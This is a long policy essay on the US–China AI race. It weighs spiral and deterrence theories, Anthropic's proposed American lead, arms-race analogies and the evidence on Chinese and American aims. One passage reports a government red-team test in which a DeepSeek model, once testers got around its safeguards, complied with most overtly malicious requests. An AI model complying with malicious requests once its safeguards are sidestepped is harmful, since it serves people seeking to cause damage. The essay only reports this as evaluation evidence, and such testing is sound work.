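These cases give good reason to doubt that Chinese developers would slow down just because American ones had. But they are poor evidence of what the Chinese government wants, because a company short of chips will look for them wherever it can, whether its government is frightened or ambitious.

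Anthropic also answers the complaint that American controls provoked China's drive to make its own chips. It points out that Made in China 2025 and the state's main chip investment fund began years before the controls, so the controls cannot have started the drive. But a government can worry about depending on a rival's chips long before the rival cuts them off, so the early start does not show that Beijing wanted more than security.

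If the United States did hold back, Chinese developers might also take less care with what they built. Anthropic, which competes with these developers, as Xiao Qian has pointed out, reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of last year. In a test run by an American government center rather than Anthropic, one DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when the testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested.

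### Leading in order to slow down, and winning outright

Supporters of an American lead disagree about its purpose. Anthropic wants the United States to be 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028. It expects this lead to deter aggression, ease the pressure that a close race would put on companies to release models before testing them properly, and give Washington leverage in talks with Beijing about AI safety.

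Leopold Aschenbrenner made a similar case in 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his book-length essay *Situational Awareness*. He thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the advantage of the American-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, which destroyed much of Iraq's large army in about 100 hours of ground fighting. He warned that the United States might not hold such a lead, because China could build power plants and data centers faster and could steal algorithms. Like Amodei, he wanted a lead large enough to allow time for safety work.

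Others want to win and say little about ever slowing down. The US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a new Manhattan Project the first of its 2024 recommendations. The program would be "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, with long-term contracts for AI, cloud and data center companies and high priority for AI in defense procurement. Critics dispute the commission's evidence that China was itself racing to AGI. Alex Karp, who heads the military software company Palantir, has said of AI that "we have to dominate". Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that whichever country puts new technology into warfare fastest will win. Transformer notes that both companies won defense contracts in the same period, worth up to $10 billion for Palantir and $249 million for Scale. These contracts are a reason to check the two men's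 claims about China, but they don't refute them. When Amodei proposed slowing down, *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) sided with President Trump against him.

The two groups would act differently only once the United States was well ahead. Until then, both want tighter chip controls and faster American progress relative to China. Some people have also sounded like each group at different times. Amodei and Pottinger (2025) told the incoming Trump administration that it could establish "a historic advantage for the U.S. and the free world". An official in Beijing who read that and then watched the controls tighten could not have known that one of the two men would call for a slower pace 20 months later.

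The plan to lead and then slow down also depends on how long safety work takes. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. A lead of several months would be too short for that, but the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for might be enough. Eli Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks the work needs many years. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he therefore wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate a joint slowdown. He would have American developers start again only if talks failed and Beijing seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as they could without losing.

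The United States cannot use the same months of its lead for both safety and deterrence. If it is 18 months ahead and uses all 18 to make its systems safe, China will have caught up by the time those systems are ready. The United States will have lost its deterrent and its leverage, and the two countries will be in the neck-and-neck race that Anthropic wants to avoid. Keeping a year in reserve for deterrence would leave six months for safety. Anthropic could reply that an advantage in computing power would keep producing new leads, but this helps only if the United States can slow work on its best models without also giving up the faster research that the extra chips allow.

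### The deterrence model as seen from Beijing

Chinese officials can also apply the deterrence model to the United States, and the three premises fit with few changes. American leaders have announced that they want global dominance in AI. Influential Americans propose to "lock in" a lead and describe the result as an overwhelming advantage. Amodei's hope for an "eternal 1991" must sound especially bad to the Chinese Communist Party, since the Soviet Communist Party lost power that year.

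A Chinese official could argue from the growth of American restrictions that restraint would not work. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai describes three stages. The first Trump administration treated competition over technology as a security matter, with AI as one technology among several. The Biden administration aimed its chip controls directly at China's ability to build frontier AI. The second Trump administration has extended the contest to whole technological ecosystems and to other countries. In the deterrence model's terms, this is the history of an expansionist state that takes each step because nobody stopped the last one. On that reading, China should make its own chips, retaliate when struck and refuse any agreement that preserves an American lead.

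Chinese state media describe American policy in much this way. As Washington added 80 companies to an export blacklist, Global Times' *US ‘China AI threat’ narrative is a recycled tech containment strategy* (2025) called warnings about Chinese AI a new version of an old excuse. When Anthropic announced Mythos, a model very good at finding software vulnerabilities, a commentary in China-US Focus predicted that the model would solidify American technological hegemony and escalate containment.

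Amodei's essay called for cooperation with China, but also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that China's commerce ministry called the essay "further proof" that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". The ministry had said almost the same about the distillation charges a few days earlier. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei was openly trying to widen the American lead while admitting that slowing AI would eventually require China's help.

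Amodei would say that the two fit together, because a state bargains better from strength. But the ministry was also treating a chief executive's essay as evidence of what the American government wanted. Liu Shaoshan, a researcher in Shenzhen, defended this reading, saying that an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" once people describe AI as the technology that will settle national security. Anthropic treats Chinese companies similarly when it describes them as under the Party's jurisdiction and control. If both sides do this, each can take an ambitious remark by any of the other's large developers as evidence of a national plan.

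None of this proves that Chinese leaders sincerely fear the United States, since state media would make the same complaints if the government simply wanted the chips. But Beijing's argument is not obviously weaker than Washington's, and each government can use its own to dismiss the other's reassurances. If both follow the deterrence model, they will behave much like governments in a spiral, except that one of them might be right about the other, whereas in a spiral both are wrong.

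### How China would respond to an overwhelming American lead

Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But like Katzke and Futerman, he worries that the advantage Amodei wants for America, which is meant to prevent aggression, could instead provoke a preventive attack by China. He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of the magazine Foreign Policy, which warned that Chinese leaders who thought American companies were near AGI might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American projects.

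Anthropic replies that an overwhelming advantage would itself deter an attack. A simple calculation shows when it would. Let *p* be the chance that an attack stops the American lead, *c* the harm the war would do to China, and *G* how much better off China would be at parity than under that lead. China can expect to gain from attacking if *pG* is greater than *c*.

Suppose that parity is worth 10 to China, that China loses 4 by going to war, and that an attack has a one-in-four chance of success. If Chinese leaders expect second place to be safe, and worth 6, then *G* is 4 and the average gain from an attack is 1. That is less than the loss of 4 from war, so they do not attack. If they expect second place to mean subjugation, worth −10, then *G* is 20 and the average gain is 5, so they attack. But if the American lead grows until an attack has only a one-in-ten chance of success, the average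 gain falls to 2, and even leaders who expect subjugation do not attack.

Anthropic may be right about a lead that already exists. The danger is greatest while the United States is still building that lead, when China can see what it is about to lose and still has some hope of preventing it. Threats of sabotage also target this period.

The political scientist Sarah Kreps has argued that developing AGI faster could improve stability, contrary to the usual fear of a race. Moving quickly might help by shortening the period in which a rival could be tempted to attack. But a sudden American advance could also cause the panic that speed was meant to prevent. People who want the United States to take the lead and then slow down for safety therefore face a trade-off, because slowing down would give China more time to consider an attack.

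The other way to prevent an attack is to make second place less frightening. Amodei wrote in his DeepSeek essay that he wanted to deny China military dominance, but not the benefits of AI in science and medicine. Aschenbrenner went further, proposing that once it was clear the United States would win, it should offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for limits on the spread of superintelligence. In the example, if China believed the promise, the value of second place would rise from −10 to 6, and China would no longer have a reason to attack.

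China might well not believe an American promise about how the United States would behave once dominant. Jervis's point that leaders cannot bind their successors applies especially to a country that no other country could still resist. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, starts from the view that Beijing will reject any agreement that puts it permanently in second place. Salib proposes that the United States threaten to throttle China's AI development to get a deal that limits both countries. This would use American strength while China can still refuse. An American promise is also easiest to believe then, because China could respond if Washington broke it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, likewise wants talks with China on AI safety alongside the export controls, without waiting for the United States to win.

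## Views that reject a choice between fear and aggression

Salib and Amodei both want to combine pressure on China with negotiation. Negotiation is unlikely to achieve much if the deterrence model is right, and pressure may backfire if the spiral model is right. A mixed policy makes more sense to scholars who think both models are incomplete. Some argue that a state can be both fearful and aggressive, and others that some rivals cannot both be safe. Still others trace the rivalry to causes inside each country, or doubt that models built for weapons apply to AI.

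### States that are both frightened and ambitious

In 1992 Glaser sorted rivals by two features, greed and insecurity. A greedy state wants to expand for reasons other than safety. An insecure state fears that others could attack or dominate it. A state can be either, both or neither, and to different degrees.

| | Secure | Insecure |
|---|---|---|
| **Not greedy** | Little reason for conflict | The rival in the spiral model |
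| **Greedy** | The rival in the deterrence model | The insecure greedy state |

The deterrence model assumes that the rival has no serious fears that pressure could worsen, and the spiral model assumes that it has no ambitions that concessions could feed. An insecure greedy state has both. Pressure gives it more to lose by expanding, but also a new reason to expand, because it now wants gains for protection as well. Concessions calm its fear but leave its ambition in place, and they make expansion seem less risky.

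Suppose that a state with both ambition and fear challenges its rival whenever the two together outweigh the harm it expects to suffer. If ambition is 4, fear is 4 and expected harm is 6, the state issues a challenge because its combined motive of 8 exceeds 6. Threats might raise expected harm to 8 but also raise fear to 7, which would bring the combined motive to 11. Concessions might lower fear to 2 but also lower expected harm to 3, which would still be less than the combined motive of 6. A policy that raised expected harm to 8 while lowering fear to 3 would prevent the challenge, because the combined motive would be only 7. These figures are only an illustration, and pressure alone would work if it raised expected harm much more than fear.

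Glaser's work suggests looking for measures that protect one side without threatening the other. He notes that a purely defensive strategy has most of the features of a cooperative policy, even if a state adopts it alone. In AI, guarding American models against theft comes closer to such a strategy than cutting off China's chips, because it takes away nothing China already had a right to. Glaser also allows for deliberately making a rival less secure, then offering relief in return for concessions. Salib's plan to threaten China's AI development to get a deal is an example of this approach.

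Glaser (2024), in *Fear Factor*, applies the usual advice about greedy states to China. The United States would strengthen its military advantages, show resolve, and use economic and political policies to weaken China. If China is insecure as well as greedy, trying to weaken it is the policy most likely to backfire.

The dispute over Taiwan shows how fear and aggression might coexist. In *Scared Strait*, Kuo, Hunzeker and Christopher (2024) accept that the United States and China may be trapped in a vicious cycle, but deny that China and Taiwan are. They argue that Beijing plainly wants political control of the island and would treat concessions as an invitation to take more. China might therefore seek only security in AI while also seeking control of Taiwan, whose factories make many of the chips used for AI.

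A single decision can look offensive or defensive depending on how far back one traces its purpose. Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, gives the example of the Soviet missiles in Cuba. At first they seem defensive, since Khrushchev feared for Cuba and for the Soviet Union. Later research indicated that he also wanted them to put pressure on West Berlin, which makes the motive offensive. But he wanted that pressure largely to keep West Germany from getting nuclear weapons and to prop up East Germany, which makes the motive defensive again. A Chinese bid for a lead in AI could have similarly layered motives.

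The diagnosis that a state is driven by both greed and fear is weak because it fits almost any behavior. If China exploits an American concession, that shows greed, and if it reacts badly to American pressure, that shows fear. Glaser also concedes that the diagnosis can lead to the same policy as uncertainty about which model applies, which was already Jervis's reason for combining firmness with reassurance. But officials who are only uncertain can drop either firmness or reassurance once they learn what the rival wants, while officials facing a state with both motives would have to keep both.

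### When no arrangement can make both sides safe

Mistrust is the main obstacle in an ordinary security dilemma, but in a deep one, removing it would not make both sides safe. Jervis lists several possible reasons: fear that the other side is gaining power, the available technology, events that neither side controls, and each side's idea of what it needs to be safe. The simplest case is two states that each feel safe only with the larger army.

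Jervis concluded that the Cold War had elements of a security dilemma but was at root "a clash of social systems". Stalin needed foreign enemies to justify his power at home. His successors wanted to avoid a great war, but they believed that history was moving toward communism and that they had a duty to help it along, so freezing the status quo made little sense to them. American leaders would gladly have frozen it but did not think they could. A 1952 planning paper said that one side would gain and the other decline. They therefore tried to reduce Soviet influence wherever they could. Jervis wrote that "it was fear that motivated the United States to seek gains", but to Moscow this looked no different from expansionism.

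If Jervis is right, there was no great missed opportunity for peace. Periods of lower tension were possible, but the Cold War could end only after Gorbachev gave up the idea that world politics was a class struggle.

The Chinese Communist Party's concern for its own survival is one reason to suspect a similar problem today. Scobell and He (2026) think that Beijing has no detailed plan to dominate the world and acts mainly from fear that Washington wants to break up China and end Party rule. They think Chinese leaders are confident about the short term but much less so about the long term. An American promise about chips or missiles would not remove that fear. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei described an "entente strategy" in which allied countries would move ahead in AI while denying chips to their rivals. As Transformer summarizes it, authoritarian countries could then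 become liberal democracies and share in AI's economic benefits, or face a superior military. Both choices are defeats for a party whose first priority is staying in power.

Still, Scobell and He also describe Beijing's intentions as "remarkably parochial and inwardly focused". A government that mainly wants to be left in charge at home wants less than Soviet leaders did, and the United States could accept that without giving up anything it needs for its own defense. Concern for the regime's survival makes the dilemma deep only if American leaders think they cannot be safe while the Party rules, or if the Party thinks it cannot be safe while a rich democracy exists.

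The belief that superintelligence is a winner-takes-all prize is more dangerous, because it can convince a government that it needs a lead to be safe. Suppose American officials feel safe only if they are at least 12 months ahead, and Chinese officials feel safe only if they are no more than 6 months behind. No gap satisfies both, even if neither government wants to conquer anyone. If the American requirement fell to 3 months, any gap between 3 and 6 months would satisfy both. The lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic recommends would therefore create a deep security dilemma unless China could accept being that far behind.

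American strategists can produce this situation even if no Chinese counterparts share their beliefs, and at present few may. Transformer points out that China's AI+ Initiative, its most detailed national plan for AI, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and that Chinese policymakers tend to treat AI more like electricity than like nuclear weapons. Chinese officials who think this way might tolerate a fairly long American lead. They would probably accept only a shorter lead if they came to believe that superintelligence was close and decisive.

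The nuclear arms competition offers some hope. After the mid-1960s, both superpowers could retaliate against any attack, and Jervis thinks "nightmares of inferiority" drove their leaders more than hopes of gain. Mutual security became possible when each side gave up hope of superiority in return for arrangements that kept the other from achieving it. By analogy, the United States and China would each have to stop seeking a decisive lead and be able to verify that the other had stopped. Rendall and colleagues expect verification to become harder because better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run.

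Negotiators facing a deep dilemma would do better to try to change each government's belief that it needs a lead. They could do this by ensuring that either side could survive falling behind, or by preventing either side from getting ahead.

### Pressure from inside each country

Jervis also discusses an explanation of the Cold War that places its causes inside the two countries. On this view, Truman had to exaggerate the Soviet threat to convince Americans that a recent ally was now dangerous. Once he had alarmed the public, leaders knew they would suffer if they tried to reduce tensions.

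*When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, makes a related argument about AI companies, which Liu summarized for Transformer. It traces how they have used the race with China to argue for government money, military contracts and lighter regulation. In 2017 Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and argued that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to compete with it. One official later decided that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, when the Senate questioned Mark Zuckerberg about the misuse of Facebook users' data, he warned that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would put American companies behind Chinese ones.

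The argument has since become routine. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that a bill requiring safety tests for powerful models would "let China take the lead on AI." When the Trump administration asked for advice on its AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and cited competition with it as a reason to loosen copyright limits on training data. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) finds a similar pattern in Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, where one chief executive urged senators not to copy China's regulations.

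Executives who believe the US is in a race with China disagree about how to win it. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) quotes Amodei calling chip sales to China "mortgaging our future as a country". Lisa Su, head of the chipmaker AMD, accepted controls on the most advanced chips but wanted to spread American technology around the world. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, and AMD sells chips, so each executive's position suits their company's business. The Bennett School's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026) suggests that the leading AI companies are in a nearly zero-sum fight for market share, and that people may be wrongly assuming the same about their countries.

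Rendall and colleagues compare this lobbying to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated foreign threats. Companies have used the race story, but the evidence that they caused American policy is weaker. China's 2017 plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030 alarmed Washington before most of the lobbying began, and the Biden administration's chip controls went against the interests of Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips. Transformer attributes the controls partly to officials, some of whom had worked at CSET, who feared that the first country to reach AGI would dominate. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, had funded CSET and, under its new name, is also Transformer's main funder. Sincere fear and outside money, as well as commercial interest, therefore shaped the controls.

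If domestic interests are the main cause, American warnings about China should increase when companies face new rules or want contracts, whatever China is doing. A Chinese concession would change little, since a company that cites China to defeat a safety bill would still want to defeat it. A Chinese threat would only help the company make its case. The remedies would be mostly domestic, such as independent assessments of Chinese AI and disclosure of who pays for warnings about it.

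China's AI program also has domestic causes. The most urgent aims of the AI+ Initiative are to boost the economy and cope with demographic problems, and China would still have these aims if the United States stopped competing. Politics can also push a government further than its leaders intend. Jackson, in *Security Dilemma Sensibility And China*, argues that hawks dominate opinion in both capitals because nobody wants to look weak. He quotes the China specialist Tong Zhao, who warns that leaders, experts and the public in China could push one another into fully mobilizing the country for war even if Xi Jinping had not decided to attack Taiwan. Jackson, who once worked on Asia policy at the Pentagon, doubts that either government's intentions are purely defensive. But he thinks even officials who want only security are caught in systems much stronger than they are.

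Foreign policy can still affect these struggles. Glaser argues that a state's actions may change a rival's behavior by shifting power between the rival's internal factions, without changing anyone's mind. New American chip controls could strengthen Chinese officials who already wanted to break with American suppliers, and a Chinese offer of inspections could help American senators who already wanted safety rules. Threats and reassurance can also make a company's warnings more or less believable, though they do not remove its interest in lighter regulation.

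Governments also have more control over the companies than a purely commercial explanation implies. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) answers the objection that government restraint is irrelevant when companies build the most powerful AI. It notes that the American military has made AI awards with a ceiling of $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and that the government may become more closely involved with such companies. This makes it harder for Beijing to dismiss the companies' ambitions as merely commercial.

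### Whether AI fits models built for weapons

Some critics think the basic mistake is treating AI as a weapon. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, called it a general-purpose technology, with uses throughout the economy, like electricity or the internal combustion engine. He argued that military competition in AI did not meet the usual definition of an arms race. Michael Wallace had proposed in 1979 that competition in an arms race makes two states' military spending grow by more than 10 percent a year, instead of the usual 4 or 5. Bloomberg Government estimated that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, about 0.7 percent of its budget of over $700 billion.

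The Pentagon would have had to add about $35 billion in AI spending in one year, or seven times its total AI spending at the time, to raise its overall budget's growth from 5 to 10 percent through AI alone. Military AI spending has grown since then. By a narrower count in Transformer, the Pentagon's request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, or about 31 percent a year, but the amount was still far too small to produce an arms race in Wallace's sense.

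Private companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers, but Scharre left private spending out because most of it does not go into weapons. Someone who expects superintelligence to overpower every military would count the data centers as the most important weapons. The dispute over the term therefore depends partly on whether one believes AI could provide a decisive strategic advantage.

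Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She found that scholars tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, although it could include one in military uses. Many prefer to call it a technology race. Some compare it to other contests, such as the race to the moon, in which Barnhart emphasizes the pursuit of prestige. Neither the spiral nor the deterrence model handles this motive well, since a state can want to be first without fearing its rival or wanting anything the rival has.

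Hatz thinks nuclear history is useful even where AI differs from nuclear weapons, because it provides concepts for describing strategic problems and warnings about failed policies. One warning is the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy. According to a study by Boudreaux and colleagues that Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

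Defenders of the spiral model can also reply that a security dilemma does not require an arms race. Scharre agrees, and thinks "security dilemma" describes military AI more accurately than "arms race". If one country automates its forces to make them react faster, others may feel they must do the same, until machines are fighting too fast for people to control. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States should respond if its rivals' machines could decide faster, "even if they're bad".

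In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, Glaser asks whether a build-up is the best way for a state to protect itself. Sometimes it is, even though the rival will respond, so calling something an arms race does not show that it is a mistake.

The objection that AI is a general-purpose technology is stronger against the idea of a finish line. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* describes one view that winning means economic supremacy, which makes the contest more like securing oil than building nuclear weapons. Two countries can both grow richer from AI, and how widely their businesses use it may matter more than who has the best model at a given moment. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian research institute oiip, nevertheless calls AI "genuinely first-past-the-post" for the United States and China. But it also finds that freely available models keep catching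 up with the best ones within months, which weakens the comparison with a finish line.

A general-purpose technology can change the balance of power more than any single weapon. Scharre notes that China had about a third of the world's manufacturing in 1790 and Europe about a quarter. By 1900, after Europe had industrialized, Europe's share was 62 percent and China's was 6 percent, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80 percent of the world's land. A Chinese official could draw a lesson from those figures, or see American limits on chips as a threat to much more than China's army, without believing in superintelligence.

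## Evidence on what Beijing and Washington want from AI

China's history of falling behind Europe gives its leaders a reason to want advanced AI whether or not they want to dominate anyone. Most of what both governments do in AI is similarly ambiguous about whether they seek dominance. Jervis faced this problem in 2001 when he asked whether the Cold War had been a security dilemma, so he began by listing what historians should find if it had been one.

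Both sides, Jervis reasoned, should have been preoccupied with defending themselves. They should have regretted the hostility and looked for ways to reduce it, but hesitated for fear that the other side would take reasonableness for weakness. They should also have passed up chances to expand unless they thought their safety depended on them, while expecting the other side to take such chances. Applied to AI, these tests would separate the two kinds of state roughly as follows:

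| | Security seeker | Expansionist state |
|---|---|---|
| **View of the rivalry** | Regrets it and looks for a way out | Sees it as a chance to get ahead |
| **Limits on AI** | Accepts them if the rival is sure to comply | Accepts them only if they hurt the rival more |
| **Chances to gain** | Passes up those it does not need for safety | Takes them when the risk is tolerable |
| **Worry about restraint** | The rival will think it weak | It will lose an opportunity |

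Jervis warned that behavior alone rarely shows whether a state is driven by hope of gain or fear of loss, because both lead to the same hostile acts. If behavior were enough, governments would recognize their own security dilemmas and deal with them. He wanted historians to look in the archives for what leaders had told each other in private. The private records of today's Chinese and American leaders are closed, so the available evidence is mainly published plans, speeches and spending.

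Evidence of what a government wants from AI helps distinguish an expansionist government from a security seeker only if one is much more likely to produce it than the other. Suppose an observer initially thinks a government is equally likely to be either. If an expansionist government would certainly publish a particular plan and a security seeker would do so 90 percent of the time, seeing the plan raises the chance that the government is expansionist only from 50 to about 53 percent. If the probabilities were 60 and 20 percent respectively, the chance would rise to 75 percent. Most public evidence on AI is closer to the first case.

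### What China's plans ask for

The 2017 plan that alarmed Washington aimed to make China the "world's primary AI innovation centre" by 2030, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026). It also called for an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan (roughly $140 billion) by then. An expansionist government would want such an industry for the power it brings, but a security-seeking one would also want it, for growth and independence, so the goal does little to show which kind of government China has.

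Xi Jinping has used more combative language. In 2018 he told the Politburo, the Party's leading body, that AI was a "key strategic lever" in global technological competition. In April 2025 he urged it to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage". This translation comes from the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, which elsewhere translates the same phrase as "gaining the upper hand and securing an advantage". An American reader who saw only the first version might think Xi was talking about a decisive strategic advantage. The second version sounds like what any leader might tell officials about an important industry, including a leader afraid of falling behind.

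Beijing's detailed instructions are mostly about using AI. One target of the AI+ Initiative is to integrate AI into 90 percent of the economy by 2030, according to The Star's *China's five-year plan emphasises 'orderly' AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026). The five-year plan that China's legislature approved in March 2026 makes the initiative a national priority. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of comments by specialists, the economist Martin Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI in the new plan, up from six in the previous one. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) counts only 30 but also finds that AI has become much more prominent. It says the previous plan treated AI mainly as a field of scientific research, while the new one focuses on raising productivity.

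Five-year plans guide budgets and officials' priorities across China, so Beijing could not easily use one to mislead foreigners without also misleading its own officials. A government that expected the first superintelligence to bring dominance would probably put as many of its scarce chips as possible into the largest training runs. China's emphasis on spreading AI through the economy is therefore some evidence that it is not now seeking a decisive strategic advantage. It is not evidence against slower ambitions, since a richer and more automated economy would also support a stronger military. Planners have also kept open the option of very large training runs by calling for work on "ultra-large" computing clusters.

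The plan also emphasizes independence from foreign suppliers. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst at the Asia Society, notes in the DigiChina collection that officials wrote the previous plan before the United States imposed its broad chip controls. That plan treated chips and AI as part of ordinary modernization. The new one stresses breaking bottlenecks and controlling critical technologies, and Chorzempa points to military metaphors such as "storm heavily fortified positions". The change is only slight evidence that Chinese leaders have become more afraid of being cut off, because an ambitious government would also want chips that no rival could withhold.

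In March 2026 China's industry minister said that AI must "remain under the control of people", and the plan calls for monitoring risks throughout an AI system's life and preparing for emergencies. The only specific dangers the plan lists are data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy. These statements may show how seriously Beijing takes safety, but they are weak evidence of whether it wants to expand, because a government that hoped to dominate others with AI would also have reason to keep its own systems under control.

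Beijing's support for open-weight models is harder to interpret. Developers of these models publish the trained parameters, so anyone can run a copy. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) calls Beijing's support a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology, and compares it to the spread of cheap Huawei equipment through American telephone networks. Xi, by contrast, described AI as a public good in July 2026, when he promoted a new World AI Cooperation Organization whose 29 founding members include no major Western democracy.

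A state trying to build a decisive lead would not normally give its best models to its rivals. But open models suit a state that wants influence, or one that fears isolation and wants foreign customers who would not want to lose access. The American AI Action Plan also recognizes the "geostrategic value" of open models. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) mentions public reports that Beijing was considering limits on exports of its most advanced models, although Chinese developers said they had felt no pressure to close their models. If Beijing imposed such limits, the open releases would no longer be a reason to doubt that it wanted a decisive lead. The limits would not prove that it did, because a frightened government would also guard its best technology.

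### The dispute over whether China is racing to AGI

In November 2024, when the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI, one of its members, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Critics searched the commission's 793-page report for evidence of this and found none. The report mentioned AGI only a handful of times, always in recommending that the United States race to build it. Its discussion of China's intentions was mainly about Beijing's wish to lead in AI and to protect its industry from American restrictions. The report called the two countries "neck and neck", as The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* notes, but the phrase referred to important new technologies in general.

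The critics also doubted that the commission understood the subject. Its report referred to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and called OpenAI a closed model, though it is a company. The report defined AGI both as AI that is at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and as AI that would surpass the sharpest minds at every task. These are different goals, so it was unclear what the United States would be racing to build. Some critics compared Helberg's claim to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned of a Soviet lead in nuclear missiles. The Soviet Union turned out to have four intercontinental missiles, while the United States had dozens.

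The critics showed that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission had not supported Helberg's claim, but they could not show that the claim was false. A secret Chinese program might not appear in a public report, and the main Chinese document they cited against the claim dated from 2017, before DeepSeek existed. Still, a commission whose job is to study China would probably have published good evidence if it had any. The commission's more recent *Two Loops* (2026) describes a different kind of competition. It argues that China can build an advantage even without the most advanced chips, by releasing open models and collecting data as its factories use them.

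The Jamestown Foundation, a research institute in Washington, makes a better case that Beijing wants AGI. It traces the goal to the 2017 plan, which listed theories of "general artificial intelligence" among its research topics. In 2020 the Beijing city government and national ministries backed a new institute to build agents with "human core cognitive abilities". In 2023 the city published measures for exploring new paths to AGI.

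The Chinese term for AGI can also mean general-purpose AI, such as an ordinary chatbot, and some of Jamestown's examples seem to use it in this weaker sense. For example, a national "general AI" competition in Anhui province in 2023, which drew more than 300 teams, was a contest for applications. Jamestown also argues that Xi's 2018 speech presupposed AGI ambitions, although he did not use the term. This makes the argument hard to test, because almost any call for scientific breakthroughs could count as support for it.

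The evidence became stronger in 2026, when China's new five-year plan called for "exploring pathways towards AGI development". Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls it the first important national policy document to mention AGI. According to Zilan Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, the plan lists AGI separately from general-purpose models, so the weaker translation no longer fits. But the plan mentions AGI only briefly, and not in its executive summary. Qian concludes that Beijing is "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning that it is interested in AGI but has not organized its policy around it. In September 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote that China's top leaders had not made AGI a national priority or target. That still seems right, though the leaders have moved closer to doing so.

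Some Chinese companies have stated more ambitious goals for AI than the government has. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, has called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek said in 2025 that the company was betting on three routes to AGI: mathematics and coding, natural language, and models that handle images and sound as well as text. Zhang Peng of Z.ai wants a system that acts in the physical world and learns from the results. He said this shortly before the company sold shares to the public, so he had a reason to sound ambitious.

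Many Chinese scientists share Zhang's view that human-level intelligence will require robots and experience of the physical world. American developers more often expect to reach it by having AI write the code and do the research for its successors. Qian thinks the Chinese view is partly sincere and partly a response to the shortage of chips, since it gives more weight to manufacturing, where China is strong. The Chinese view also implies slower progress than American companies expect.

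Yet Chinese developers are also automating AI research, often without calling it a step toward AGI. In February 2026 MiniMax said AI was writing 80 percent of its new code. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, reported a system that found more than 100 new designs for neural networks in two days. Anyone who judges China's effort by how often its officials and executives mention AGI could therefore miss important work. But companies would automate coding to save time and money even if neither they nor Beijing believed in superintelligence.

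Even clear proof that China was racing to build AGI would not show that it wanted to dominate, since fear of an American lead could also make it race. Judging Beijing's aims would require knowing what it would do with AGI and whether it would accept a reliable agreement that neither side build it. Helberg's critics and defenders have mostly argued about how hard China is trying to build AGI, which matters for American planning but does not show whether the spiral or the deterrence model fits.

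### What Washington says about winning

American leaders fail Jervis's test of regret more plainly than Chinese leaders do. The AI Action Plan aims for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" (quoted in Chorzempa). Rendall and colleagues report that President Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and promised that the United States will stay ahead of China and everyone else. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President Vance said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. Leaders who felt trapped in a contest they did not want would more naturally say they wished to end it.

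Some of this language is probably meant for voters and investors. Some may come from the belief that only the leading country is safe. Jervis mentions a minister of Catherine the Great who similarly thought that a state that stopped growing would begin to rot. In June 2026, the lawmakers Brian Mast and Jim Banks worried about China eroding the American lead, according to Lucy Quaggin's *US officials fear ‘supervillain’ China pulling ahead in AI race* (2026). They could value the lead in itself or think that losing it would be dangerous.

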